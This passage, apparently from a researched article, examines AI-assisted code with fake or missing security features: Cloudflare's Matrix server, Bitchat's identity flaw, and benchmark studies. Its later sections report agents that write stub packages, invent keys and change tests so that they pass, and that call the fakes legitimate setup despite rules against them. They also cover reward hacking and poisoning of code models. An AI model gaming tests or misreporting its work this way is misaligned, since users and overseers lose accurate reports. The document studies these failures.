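
```typescript
async function banMember(room, sender, target) {
  // TODO: Check authorization
  await saveBan(room, target);
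}
```

The function works whenever a moderator bans someone. It also works when a member with no special rights bans the moderator.

Jade Ellis, who develops Matrix server software, was among the first to object. She told The Stack that she thought the idea was a cool use for Matrix until she read the post and found overblown claims and plain errors. *Cloudflare Matrix Homeserver* (2026), a blog entry that collects reactions from the following day, quotes her complaint that the code did none of the core things that make Matrix secure and able to work across servers. She wrote that the code was full of comments about authorization checks still to be done.

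Matrix co-founder Matthew Hodgson replied on the Matrix website. According to InfoQ, he wrote that the post "severely overclaimed the scope of the project" and that the code was not yet a functional Matrix server. The code didn't check permissions or enforce power levels, and he compared it to a file system that ignores permissions.

The program could evidently carry messages, despite this harsh verdict. *Matrix Homeserver on Cloudflare Workers*, a copy of the reworded README, lists successful tests with three versions of Element, a popular Matrix client, and offers a live demonstration. Both descriptions can be true because people who exchange messages through ordinary clients don't normally try to ban the moderator, so they never run into the missing check.

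The server still needs to check who may join a room, even when messages are end-to-end encrypted. Kuntz correctly explains that clients encrypt messages before the server receives them, so the server can't simply read them. But a client normally shares its message keys with the people the server lists as members of the room. If the server doesn't check who may join, a stranger can get onto that list and receive the keys to later messages, even though the encryption works as intended.

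#### How much AI wrote

The first critics inferred AI involvement from indirect signs, such as a misaligned diagram in the README, which are weak evidence on their own. The reworded README is better evidence because its author says he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.5 to help with the implementation and so speed up the demonstration.

"Assisted" can mean that AI wrote a few functions or the entire program. Cloudflare's correction didn't clarify how AI was used, according to the blog entry that collected the reactions. "AI-assisted code with missing permission checks" is therefore a reasonable description. It is not publicly known whether the agent or Kuntz first wrote "production-grade".

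Hodgson was sympathetic to Kuntz, suggesting that someone who uses a language model to prototype an unfamiliar protocol may not know where to check whether the agent is overstating the truth. If so, Kuntz was the first reader misled by the false description. This is plausible, though anyone who opened the file would need little expertise to understand a comment reading "TODO: Check authorization". Hodgson also thought the demonstration succeeded in showing how Workers operate, and that the code could become the basis of a working server. He had some reason to be diplomatic, since he said in the same reply that he hoped Cloudflare would become a paying member of the Matrix foundation.

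#### What the correction changed

About six hours after publication, according to InfoQ, Cloudflare added a note describing the server as a proof of concept and a personal project. The post originally ended by claiming that Cloudflare's team was using the server for real encrypted communications. In the updated version, Kuntz writes only that he has been experimenting with it. The README now also warns that nobody endorses the software as ready for production.

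This is an improvement, because readers who know that a program is a prototype will expect gaps, and an unfinished check that its author has announced is an ordinary placeholder. But InfoQ notes that the update didn't retract the specific technical claims. The post still lists event authorization and state resolution among the parts that the project carried over, and the reworded README still lists both under compliance with the Matrix standard. The README also kept the button that lets anyone install the server with one click. Unless someone wrote the missing checks in the meantime, the feature list is still inaccurate, even though the general description above it is now accurate.

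The updated post is also inconsistent in ways a non-specialist could spot. It names one Matrix server, Synapse, as the starting point, but later describes lessons from porting a different one, Tuwunel. It says the project uses the programming language TypeScript, but illustrates its handling of encryption keys with code in another language, Rust. The copy of the project on GitHub contains only TypeScript, so the Rust example, which includes a comment that two clients can never claim the same one-time key, isn't the code that runs. The TypeScript version may handle this correctly, but the Rust example isn't evidence that it does.

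### Bitchat and the question of who is at the other end

Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter and of the payments company Block, released Bitchat in July 2025, six months before Cloudflare's post. It is an app for private messages that works without an internet connection by passing them between phones over Bluetooth. If the recipient is out of range, other people's phones relay the message, over at most seven steps according to TechSpot's download page.

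The launch material presented Bitchat as secure. *Jack Dorsey says his ‘secure’ new Bitchat app has not been tested*, a news report from the days after the release, notes that Dorsey's technical paper described a design that "prioritizes" security, although he admitted that nobody had reviewed or tested the code for security problems. He then added a warning to the project's page telling people not to rely on the app's security until someone had reviewed it. According to Futurism, which summarised the same reporting, the warning appeared only after the launch, when researchers had already begun to find flaws.

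The most important flaw concerned identity. The security researcher Alex Radocea showed that an attacker could impersonate a user's trusted contact, and Trail of Bits' *Building secure messaging is hard*, an analysis by a security consulting firm, confirmed the finding. Radocea's attack was a man-in-the-middle attack. In general, such an attack on a chat between Alice and Bob proceeds like this:

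1. Alice's phone announces her name and her public key, which others need in order to encrypt messages to her.
2. The attacker, Mallory, gives Bob's phone a different public key and presents it as Alice's.
3. Bob's phone accepts the key without adequate proof and encrypts his message with it.
4. Mallory decrypts the message, reads it, encrypts it again with Alice's real key and passes it on.

Alice and Bob see a normal conversation. If the cipher is sound, an expert who examined only the encryption would find nothing wrong. Bitchat's design also makes it easy for an attacker to get between them, because the app routinely relays messages to distant contacts through strangers' phones.

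Trail of Bits called the problems fundamental design flaws rather than minor coding errors. The second, less urgent one was that Bitchat kept the same encryption keys for a whole session, while leading messaging apps change keys with every message so that a stolen key exposes less. Trail of Bits thought this would matter only to users with unusual needs.

#### Whether AI was responsible

The evidence that AI helped to write Bitchat comes from *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. The host, Sonya Huang, says in her introduction that people have used Goose, Block's AI coding agent, for everything from Dorsey's first version of Bitchat to hobby projects. She doesn't say how much of the app Goose wrote, or whether it wrote the identity check.

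The agent may also not have been the source of the flaw. If the fault lay in the design, as Trail of Bits concluded, any programmer or agent who followed the design would have reproduced it. Dorsey said that the basic functions worked within a day and that he hadn't thought the security through. People made that kind of mistake long before they had coding agents. Bitchat is good evidence that a working app can have a broken identity check, but we can infer very little from it about AI.

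#### The defence, and the repairs

Trail of Bits accepted the criticism of the software but objected to the conclusion that Dorsey didn't take security seriously. He had published the complete code, which made Radocea's review possible. He had also fixed a separate memory error less than four hours after learning of it.

The firm argued more broadly that secure messaging is hard for everyone, and that confirming a contact's identity is the hardest part. Apps such as Signal let two people compare a code in person, but most users rarely do. A stronger solution is a public log of everyone's keys, in which a false key would stand out. Only large organisations, including Google, Meta and Signal, have managed to run one, and the approach suits services with central servers, which Bitchat doesn't have.

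This explains why Bitchat's problem has no perfect solution, but it doesn't excuse the original version. Trail of Bits itself noted that this kind of attack would be much harder against Signal and was fairly easy against Bitchat. It also criticised Dorsey for talking about protests in Kenya at the launch, when his own warning ruled out using the app for them. It called one news article absurd for ranking the week-old app above WhatsApp based on its feature list.

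On 15 July Dorsey announced that Bitchat now used Noise, an established framework for setting up encrypted connections. According to the release notes on TechSpot, it uses the Noise XX variant, and the update is a breaking change for private messages, so old and new versions can't exchange them. In Noise XX, each phone sends its long-term public key and proves that it holds the matching private key, so an attacker who has only copied Alice's public key can't complete the exchange.

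Noise can confirm that someone holds a private key, but not whose key it is. If Mallory introduces herself as Alice the first time she contacts Bob, she can prove that she holds her own private key, and the connection will succeed. The repair therefore lets Bob's phone recognise a person whose key it already trusts, but on first contact Bob still has to compare codes with Alice in some other way.

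*Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (2025), a study that simulates networks like Bitchat's, reports that protesters used the app in large demonstrations against Nepal's government.

*Distributed Accountability in Democracy* models Bitchat partly for that reason. Those protests took place in September 2025, after the switch to Noise, so the original flaw probably didn't affect the people in them. But the case shows how soon an experimental app can reach people who could be arrested because of a false contact. A later version of the README, *bitchat*, still warned that private messages had not had an outside security review and that people shouldn't use them for anything sensitive.

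### A weaker substitute, an absent check and a false report

The projects in these cases failed in three ways, and most failed in more than one. Some code provided less protection than the feature required, some provided none at all, and some was described to people inaccurately.

| Project | Weaker substitute | Absent protection | False or premature report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy International's chat client | Home-made encryption | Encryption, at first and again after its removal | Inaccurate accounts of the work, and silence about the removal |
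| Privacy International's homeserver | The same keys for every installation | Permanent storage of keys | "100% complete", with tests that the assistant had rigged |
| Privacy International's health app | Passwords hashed without a salt | None reported | None reported |
| Cloudflare's homeserver | None reported | Permission checks and state resolution | "Production-grade" |
| Bitchat | An identity check that an attacker could defeat | None reported | "Secure", before anyone had reviewed it |

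A weaker substitute is the hardest of these flaws to recognise, because the code does contain a security mechanism. Radocea had to understand how Bitchat established trust before he could show that the method failed. A missing check is easier to find if the reader knows it should exist, and at Cloudflare the comments marked where it belonged.

A false report is harmful because it discourages people from checking the code. It can also be false about what changed rather than about the current code. Someone who saw only the last version of the chat client would find a program without encryption, which Matrix permits. They would have to compare it with the previous version, or with the assistant's account of its work, to learn that the developer had asked for encryption and then lost it.

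Cloudflare could correct the "production-grade" claim within hours by editing a few sentences, but the edit didn't help anyone who had already installed the server. Dorsey issued a warning just as quickly, but fixing Bitchat required a new protocol that was incompatible with the old one.

### Why three cases can't give a rate

People write about failures, and rarely about an agent that correctly installs a standard encryption library. These cases also became public because of who was involved. Matrix developers read Cloudflare's code because a well-known company had announced it, and researchers examined Bitchat because Dorsey is famous. An unknown company with the same missing permission check might never find out about it, or might find out only when it is attacked.

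The number of published cases is therefore compatible with almost any failure rate. If agents built a million programs with a login or encryption feature, a failure rate of one in ten thousand would leave a hundred with false security claims, and a rate of one in ten would leave a hundred thousand. The press could report the same three cases either way.

Privacy International's experiments are somewhat better in this respect, because the group described all four of its projects, including the parts that worked. But four projects is a small sample, and the group set out to examine risks. It concluded that the assistants became less reliable the longer they worked on a complex problem. The contrast between the Matrix programs and the simpler health app fits that conclusion, but it could also arise because Matrix is harder to implement. The health app's unsalted passwords also differ from the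 genuine password hashes in Ong and Vikati's sessions, possibly because the models, instructions or dates were different.

None of the three cases includes a comparison with programmers who worked without AI. These programmers also leave TODO comments in unfinished code and misjudge their own encryption, as the mistakes at Ashley Madison showed. To find out whether AI makes these problems more common, researchers would have to give the same tasks to AI and to programmers working without it, then count every result, including the sound programs.

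## How often models write insecure security code

Researchers have measured how often models write insecure security code, with results from 6% to 89%. These studies count insecure code in general or cryptographic misuse, not false claims to implement a security feature, so they put only loose bounds on how often models write fake security features. Much of the code behind a high rate may use real ciphers with badly chosen settings, and the tests may miss some fakes even when the measured rate is low.

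### Cryptography written in a single attempt

The highest rates come from CIPHER, the Python benchmark by Manolov and colleagues. They wrote 150 programming tasks, such as encrypting a message or checking a chain of certificates, and worded each in three ways. The neutral prompt asked for production-ready code without mentioning security. The secure prompt listed good practices and forbade known mistakes. The insecure prompt invited a mistake, for example by asking the model to switch off certificate checks for compatibility. Seven models answered all 450 prompts five times each, producing 15,750 programs.

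Another model, GPT-4o, then searched each program for 58 types of flaw and had to cite the lines that contained them. The share of programs with at least one flaw ranged from 56% for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small model, to 89% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, it was 70%.

These rates are high partly because the standard is strict. Manolov and colleagues count a program as vulnerable if it has a single flaw, because an attacker needs only one. They also count a missing step as a flaw unless the prompt assigns it to other code. Some of the 58 types of flaw are minor, such as keeping a password in memory longer than necessary or in copies that the program can't erase. Python programs can't reliably erase ordinary text from memory, so a strict judge could flag a Python program that calls bcrypt correctly. People checked 210 of GPT-4o's judgements and found that about 86% were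 right.

A small model did best, which is also odd. Perhaps stronger models write longer programs with more features, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. I wouldn't use the ranking to choose a model.

*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) tested Java programs for a narrower list of flaws. It set 12 tasks that rely on Java's built-in security functions, from hashing to certificate checks. Each task was worded three ways, and each model wrote 30 programs per wording. A program was valid if it compiled and used the Java function that the task required. The first author and a specialised scanner, CryptoGuard, then checked for 13 kinds of misuse, including predictable keys and too few iterations when turning a password into a key.

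When the prompt didn't mention security, 36.6% of the valid programs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained misuse, as did 58.5% of those by Llama 3.3, an older Meta model. Lu and colleagues took the tasks from Mousavi and colleagues, who had found misuse in about 70% of ChatGPT's programs in 2024.

Two features of the set-up may have raised the rates. GPT-5.5 ran with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and every program had to include a short demonstration. The easiest way to demonstrate a password function is to write a sample password into the source code, which is one of the 13 kinds of misuse.

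*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* tested 240 programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder wrote to encrypt data with AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. Only 56 compiled, and the researchers' own checker reported a vulnerability in 32 of those, or 57%. That rate depends heavily on what the checker counts as a flaw.

All 32 programs called `unwrap()` on a cryptographic operation, which stops the program if the operation fails. Someone could crash a server by sending it a corrupted message. This is a weakness, but the program still rejects the altered message and the attacker reads nothing. Only two programs had a critical flaw. One reused a nonce, and the other had its key in the source code. The failure rate is 57% if a crash counts as a failure and 3.6% if it doesn't.

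The 240 programs may also be closer to 24 independent ones. The researchers collected ten programs for each combination of model, cipher and prompt, but they set the models to choose the most likely token every time, which tends to produce nearly identical answers to repeated requests.

The 184 programs that didn't compile most often failed because they called a function that doesn't exist. Unlike a hallucinated security feature, an invented function is rejected by the compiler immediately. The paper may overstate how many programs called invented functions. It gives `generate_nonce()` as an example, but one of the study's own prompts recommends that function, and a program that calls it did compile. Some of the failed programs probably had a smaller mistake, such as a missing import.

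### Whether it helps to ask for secure code

In CIPHER, asking for security made little difference. Across all seven models, 76.9% of programs had a flaw after an insecure prompt, 74.2% after a neutral one and 71.7% after a secure one. GPT-5.1 Codex did worse with secure prompts (73.7%) than with insecure ones (65.3%). Manolov and colleagues found that secure prompts often prevented the particular mistake they warned about but not others. A model told to use a fresh starting value for each encryption might do so but still leave out authentication.

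Lu and colleagues had more success with a general instruction to write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms. It cut GPT-5.5's misuse rate from 36.6% to 17.7%, but Llama's by only about five percentage points. Reference material helped more. GPT-5.5's rate fell as low as 5.6% when software added five relevant passages from manuals, code examples and lists of known mistakes.

When given only passages from the list of known mistakes, GPT-5.5 produced 1,016 valid programs with no detected misuse. The list described the same kinds of misuse that the researchers were grading, so the result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 can avoid a mistake someone has just described to it, but weak evidence that it can avoid unlisted ones. False algorithm names weren't among the 13 kinds of misuse.

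One prompt in the Rust study made the models answer three questions before writing any code, including how to generate keys and nonces securely. According to the paper, models that answered correctly still failed to produce compilable, secure code. Only 4 of the 60 resulting programs compiled, compared with 21 of 60 when the prompt simply asked for the program.

### Why the task matters so much

An overall misuse rate can hide large differences between tasks. In the Java study, every valid program that Llama wrote for symmetric encryption, key derivation, certificate checks and three other tasks contained misuse, while none of its valid programs for digital signatures or public-key encryption did. GPT-5.5 had no detected misuse in those two tasks or in random number generation, but it often failed at deriving keys from passwords, storing keys and opening secure connections.

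Lu and colleagues attribute the failures to decisions that the prompt leaves unstated. For example, to derive a key from a password securely, a program needs a random salt, a high iteration count and a safe way to handle the password. A prompt that asks only for a key mentions none of these, and the program will run without them.

Rahman and colleagues' SPLASH study measured the same effect on a much larger scale. It used 899 tasks, each with functional and security tests that ran in an isolated environment. Of these, 819 were Python tasks from an existing collection, and the researchers wrote 16 to cover neglected areas, including password hashing. No prompt mentioned a security requirement. Eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini each wrote six programs per task.

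Across all systems in the study, 38,774 programs passed their functional tests, but 14,495 of them (37%) failed a security test. The share of working programs that were insecure ranged from 24% to 60% for the open-weight models and was 21% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The task accounted for 57% of the variance in whether a working program was insecure, and the model for only 6%. If every model wrote insecure code for task A and secure code for task B, the task would account for all of the variance and the model for none. The real figures are less extreme, but the task is still a much better predictor of whether a program is insecure than the model that wrote it.

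Both percentages depend on which tests and models the researchers chose. Most models will fail a security test that enforces a limit the prompt never states, and in one category of weakness 98% of the tasks had such a test. The 6% comes from a group of mostly small and medium-sized open-weight models, and it would probably be higher if stronger models had attempted all 899 tasks.

Rahman and colleagues also tested two frontier models, the newest in any of these studies, on 80 of the tasks. Of the working programs, 6% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 8% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were insecure. One or two tasks could account for the gap between the models, and Rahman and colleagues call the results directional. The 80 tasks are also a different mix from the full 899, so the 6% can't be compared directly with the 24% to 60%. Still, the difference is large enough that older results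 are a poor guide to the best models.

#### Why a second attempt rarely helps

A programmer who distrusts an insecure program and asks the model for another may well get a second insecure one. In the SPLASH study, each model attempted each task three times at each randomness setting, so each program had at most two others to compare it with. For 86% of the insecure programs, all of those others were insecure too. If flaws occurred at random in 37% of programs, two others would both be insecure only about 14% of the time.

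If a model stores passwords the same way three times in a row, that consistency is not evidence that the method is safe. The frontier models made fewer of these mistakes, but they too repeated the ones they made.

### What changes when an agent does the work

All the results so far come from models that write a program and stop. A coding agent can run its code, read the errors and try again, which should fix the compilation failures that dominated the Rust study. It won't necessarily fix security flaws, because an insecure program produces no error. Rahman and colleagues tested two agents that could take up to ten steps, and found that 31% of one agent's working programs were insecure and 34% of the other's. The agents used small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about commercial products.

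In April 2026, Ong and Vikati tested two commercial products, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Both stored passwords with genuine password hashes in all 12 sessions. Claude Code used bcrypt with its default work factor of 12. Codex used PBKDF2 whenever the application was built with FastAPI, a Python web framework, and scrypt whenever it was built with Next.js, a JavaScript one.

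Twelve successes out of 12 is encouraging, but a true failure rate as high as 22% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. This calculation understates the uncertainty because the sessions were similar to one another, with the same prompts repeated three times for each agent and framework.

The agents did worse on protections that nobody had requested. Nine of the 12 applications accepted the one-letter password "a", which a thief would guess almost immediately even if the hash were slow. None of the 12 limited repeated login attempts. Ong and Vikati note that many companies limit attempts elsewhere, for example in a service that filters web traffic, so the omission may matter less.

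The prompt told the agents to accept only CSV and JSON files, but Claude Code's upload page accepted an `.exe` program in two of three Next.js sessions. In one session where Codex wrote its own login tokens, the code did not validate the field that specifies the signing algorithm. An attacker may be able to exploit this by sending a token that specifies no algorithm.

Much of the variation came from the framework. Both agents passed 92% to 96% of the tests of stated requirements with FastAPI, but averaged 73% to 75% with Next.js. FastAPI has built-in tools for several of the tested features, such as validating requests and controlling which other websites may call the application. With Next.js, the agents had to write more of this code themselves, and they made more mistakes.

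#### Fake encryption in live applications

An audit of real applications comes closer to counting false security features. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 live web applications built with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that creates software from plain-language requests. They selected only projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and checked that AI had introduced each flaw. AI tools flagged possible vulnerabilities, and two of the researchers confirmed each one by reading the code and examining the website. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the 200 applications had at least one.

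The researchers also worked out how each vulnerability had arisen. They attribute 174 to designs that only needed to work in a demonstration, including dummy encryption functions, fixed demonstration keys and placeholder permission checks. One application stored secret access tokens in the user's browser with a function called `securelyStoreTokens`, which relied on this:

```typescript
private encrypt(text) {
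  return btoa(text) // Base64, for demo
}
```

Base64 rewrites data using 64 common characters. It has no key, so anyone can reverse it in a moment. The comment is accurate, but both function names are wrong. This is a documented case similar to the made-up `bcrypt_hash`, though "encrypt" is less specific because it doesn't refer to a particular cipher.

Another 50 vulnerabilities came from security work marked as unfinished in the code. In one application, the login function had a TODO comment where the password check belonged, and it logged in anyone who entered a registered email address. A further 100 arose when someone fixed a visible error by weakening a security control, much as the assistant did when it removed the encryption from Privacy International's chat client.

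The false idea sometimes came from a person. One project's instructions told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character a fixed number of places, so that it would be safe to publish the "encrypted" key with the code. The agent did this and stored the result under a name that began with `encrypted`. Deng and colleagues found only nine vulnerabilities that followed from insecure instructions, but they could count one only if the instruction was still in the project's files or comments.

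The demonstration designs and unfinished work account for 224 vulnerabilities, about 19% of the total and slightly more than one per application. I would treat that as a rough guide to how common false features are, because it includes some flaws that aren't false claims, such as a real cipher with a fixed demonstration key, and the other categories may contain false claims. The sampled projects are also public, and half were built in little more than a week, so they may not represent software that companies write and review.

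### How often the label itself is false

The studies would treat the convincing fake from earlier, with its random salt and its `$2b$12$` string, in very different ways.

| Study | How the researchers judged a program | Probable verdict on the fake `bcrypt_hash` |
|---|---|---|
| Manolov and colleagues | GPT-4o read the code and ignored names and comments | Weak password protection, the same as an honestly labelled SHA-256 |
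| Lu and colleagues | The program had to call a required Java function and then avoid 13 kinds of misuse | Invalid, so absent from the misuse rate |
| Rahman and colleagues | Security tests, including one that hashes the same password twice | Secure on that test, because the salt makes the two hashes differ |
| Deng and colleagues | Two researchers read the code and checked for a way to exploit it | A vulnerability, grouped by its cause and not by its false name |

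A fake security feature would raise the rate of insecure code in one study, lower it in another and not be counted in a third. None of the published totals separates fakes from other flaws.

In the Java study, a program counted as invalid if it replaced the required security function with something else. Only 61 of GPT-5.5's 1,080 programs were invalid for any reason, and the success rates for individual tasks imply that 60 of those came from the tasks that involved checking certificates and server names. In the other ten tasks, then, 899 of 900 programs compiled and called the genuine function, though they often misused it.

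The certificate and server-name tasks are harder to interpret. In Java, a programmer can write a certificate check as a method that the system calls, and a method with an empty body accepts every certificate. A program with an empty check would compile and call the right functions, so the researchers would count it as valid and record improper certificate validation. It would also be a clear hallucinated security feature. All of Llama's valid programs for the certificate task contained misuse, but the published results don't separate empty checks from incomplete ones.

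In the Rust study, one of the checker's rules flags programs that import the basic AES cipher without an authenticated mode, which would be a false version of AES-256-GCM. It flagged none of the 56 programs that compiled, though it covers only one obvious substitute and not every possible one.

Together with the 12 agent sessions, these results suggest that recent models rarely replace a well-known primitive when it is easy to use. Password login is a very common programming task, and public code contains many examples that call bcrypt. Rarer tasks are probably riskier. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026), a survey of research on AI-built software, reports that models most often invent library functions when the library is rarely used.

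How common a task is only partly explains how well models do it. In the Rust study, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder produced 38 working programs for AES-256-GCM and none for ChaCha20-Poly1305, which fits the idea that models do better with the more widely used cipher. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with ChaCha20-Poly1305, producing 15 working programs for it and only 3 for AES-256-GCM. A model can evidently use one library well and a similar one badly, and its users have no simple way to tell in advance.

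The setting also matters. Codex, running GPT-5.4, used PBKDF2 correctly in three login systems, but the newer GPT-5.5 often made mistakes when deriving keys from passwords in Java. Codex was building a familiar kind of application and could run its code, while GPT-5.5 had one attempt at an isolated program, with its reasoning turned off. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

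In the tests where models usually used genuine primitives, those primitives were easily available. The Rust prompts named the library to use, the Java functions came with the language, and Ong and Vikati's agents could install any package they liked. A model asked for Argon2 in a web browser with no new packages, as in the earlier example, has to write the algorithm itself, use something else or admit that it can't do the job. The low rate of substitution in these tests may not hold for such a request.

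## Why models write code that does not do what its name says

Nobody appears to have tested directly why a model writes a fake security feature. The available evidence comes from similar failures, such as stand-ins for missing packages and programs that pass their tests without performing the intended task. It supports several explanations, and more than one can apply to the same function.

### Imitation of names and of insecure code

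A model learns to write code by predicting text, and short, common sequences are the easiest to learn. The name `bcrypt`, the prefix `$2b$` and the text "OrpheanBeholderScryDoubt" are short and look much the same wherever they appear in public code. The algorithm is long and must be exact. Someone who writes bcrypt without a library must start from the 1,042 numbers in Blowfish's tables, which take 8,336 hexadecimal digits to write out. If a model got each digit right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would write the tables correctly about once in 4,200 attempts. At 99.99% accuracy, it would succeed 43% of the time.

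One wrong digit in bcrypt's tables would hardly weaken the function, which would still be slow, but its hashes wouldn't match those of other bcrypt programs. Leaving out the tables avoids the need to reproduce them exactly, and the code can still have the right name and output format.

This explains only the fakes in which the model writes out the algorithm itself. A call to a bcrypt library takes one line, and that line also appears many times in public code. If models imitate public code, they should call the real function when they can, and recent models nearly always did in the tests described earlier.

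Models also learn from human code that is itself insecure. In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) found 3,426 posts about encrypting data in Java on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. About 92% broke at least one of 13 security rules. The rules are strict, since they forbid any use of CBC, an older mode of encryption that doesn't detect altered messages. But the most common violations also included writing keys into the source code, which few experts would defend.

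Firouzi and Ghafari then gave 100 of the questions to ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5. All 100 contained violations, and the model repeated almost all of them in its answers. Asking for a secure solution removed the violations in 42 cases, and pointing to the faulty line removed them in another 26. GPT-3.5 is old, and the experiment shows copying from the prompt, not from training text. The result is still relevant to coding agents because they read a project's existing code before adding to it.

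Documentation can teach mistakes as well. Trail of Bits' *Carelessness versus craftsmanship in cryptography* describes two libraries for the AES cipher, aes-js and pyaes. In the mode called CTR, AES needs a nonce, here called an initialisation vector (IV). If the programmer doesn't supply one, both libraries use the number 1. The example in pyaes's own instructions leaves it out:

```python
aes = pyaes.AESModeOfOperationCTR(key)
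```

CTR mode encrypts a message P by combining it with a stream of bits K, using an operation called XOR that undoes itself when repeated. The key and the IV determine K, so two messages with the same key and IV get the same stream. An attacker who knows the first message can then read the second without the key:

```
C1 = P1 XOR K
C2 = P2 XOR K
P2 = C1 XOR C2 XOR P1
```

strongMan, a tool for managing virtual private networks, used this default to encrypt both private keys and certificates. Much of a certificate is predictable, so anyone who obtained the database file could have worked out K and decrypted the private keys. The maintainer replaced the library after Trail of Bits reported the problem.

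Nobody has updated either library since 2018, so people made this mistake well before coding agents existed. GitHub estimates that more than 700,000 projects include aes-js directly or indirectly, but only those that use CTR mode without an IV have this flaw. A model trained on public code has probably seen the one-line version often. That would teach it to misuse a real cipher, but not to put bcrypt's name on something else.

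#### Evidence that training text is the cause

Researchers usually infer that models imitate human code because the code they write resembles it. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave seven models 500 programming tasks. Every model sometimes wrote `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for n integers, without checking the size of n. If n is large enough, the multiplication overflows to a small number and the program reserves too little memory. They suggest that the models learned this from C code on the internet, which mostly lacks the check. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the weaknesses it found in every model it tested.

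Experiments that change the training data provide more direct evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which a handful of crafted files steered a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code*, such an attack can make a tool suggest AES in ECB mode, which reveals patterns in the text because it encrypts identical blocks the same way. These deliberate attacks show that insecure training text can cause insecure output, but not that it caused the insecure code in any particular program.

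*Security of LLM-generated Code* compared seven tools and found that many used SHA-256 for passwords but none used MD5, an older hash function with well-known flaws that programmers once widely used for the same purpose. MD5's absence is hard to explain by copying alone. Filtering or later training may have removed it. If so, the models learned to avoid MD5 without learning that passwords need a slower hash function than SHA-256.

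### When the real component is out of reach

Imitation doesn't explain why an agent would write a substitute for a package it would normally install. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Robin Matter, 2026) tested what agents do when they can't install a package.

Each test project needed a package that the agent couldn't legitimately get, for example because it was on a company's private server. The agent had to set up the project and run its tests, which could pass only if the agent wrote a replacement for the package or changed the tests. In the first runs, the agents tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a stub. The agent SetupX, running the model Qwen3.5 Plus, also wrote a stub in all 16 runs of a later experiment that had no rule against doing so.

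In each of three real projects, Matter removed a component that was still available from a public source, and SetupX found and restored the correct one instead of writing a stand-in.

A fourth project shows how a missing component can lead to a fake security feature. Matter added a test that checked the signature on a webhook, an automatic message from one web service to another. The correct signature depended on a secret key that wasn't in the project. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a package that returned this key, then changed the signature that the test expected. The finished check would have rejected messages signed with the real key and accepted messages signed with the invented one, which anyone could read in the code.

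Matter also added a rule to SetupX's instructions that forbade replacements and required the agent to report failure instead. It still wrote a replacement in 15 of 24 runs, sometimes just after quoting the rule. In one run, it noted that the rule prohibited stubs, then described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

To find out what would stop this, Matter built a simpler agent and varied its instructions. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with passing tests, which on these projects meant the agent had cheated.

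| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against gaming tests | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| A policy that also forbids stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| That policy and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| A direct rule against stand-ins in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| The direct rule, the reporting tool and a stop after any report | 0 | 0 |

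The reporting tool had no effect by itself, and neither model used it. The agents mostly stopped writing substitutes once a rule named that behaviour, but Qwen also needed a way to finish. With only that rule, it avoided cheating in 13 runs but kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. This suggests that agents write substitutes partly because they have no accepted way to give up.

Programmers often have a legitimate reason to use a stand-in, such as a dummy payment service while they test the rest of a program. In these experiments, though, the two established agent systems usually marked the set-up as successful, so a user would have believed the real package was there. The study covered only a few models and projects, and it didn't focus on cryptographic packages.

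Users have reported similar behaviour when a program won't build. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 issues filed on GitHub about AI coding tools. In one, an agent that had to fix mismatched data types commented out the broken validation code and left TODO comments in its place. The agent later wrote, "I was taking shortcuts by commenting out code instead of properly fixing the issues." This describes the change accurately but is weak evidence of its cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of how it chose its earlier output.

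### Rewards for passing tests and reporting success

An emphasis on passing tests can make substitution harder to prevent. Repo2Run, the other established agent system in Matter's study, reminded the model after every step to get the tests to pass. Even with the direct rule, the reporting tool and the automatic stop, its agents cheated in 13 of 16 runs. They cheated in none after Matter removed the reminder and used a prompt that put less weight on the tests. But agents can also cheat without that emphasis. In another comparison, which had no rule against stand-ins, Matter only asked agents to report whether the tests passed, and all 24 runs on impossible projects still ended with a fake package.

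Training may create the same pressure before anyone writes a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic test scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a task requires bcrypt, and the only test is an ordinary login, which a fake version also passes. If the bcrypt library fails to install in one attempt in five, the real version scores 0.8 on average and the fake scores 1.0, so training favours the fake.

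*The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes the general point that a test which passes incorrect solutions reinforces incorrect behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent actively exploits the scoring to pass without solving the task.

A benchmark called ImpossibleBench measures this with tasks that no honest solution can pass, because the tests contradict the written instructions. According to *Truthgate* (2026), frontier models often pass anyway. They edit the tests, treat the tested inputs as special cases, or redefine what it means for two values to be equal. A made-up example shows how the last method works:

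```python
class Answer:
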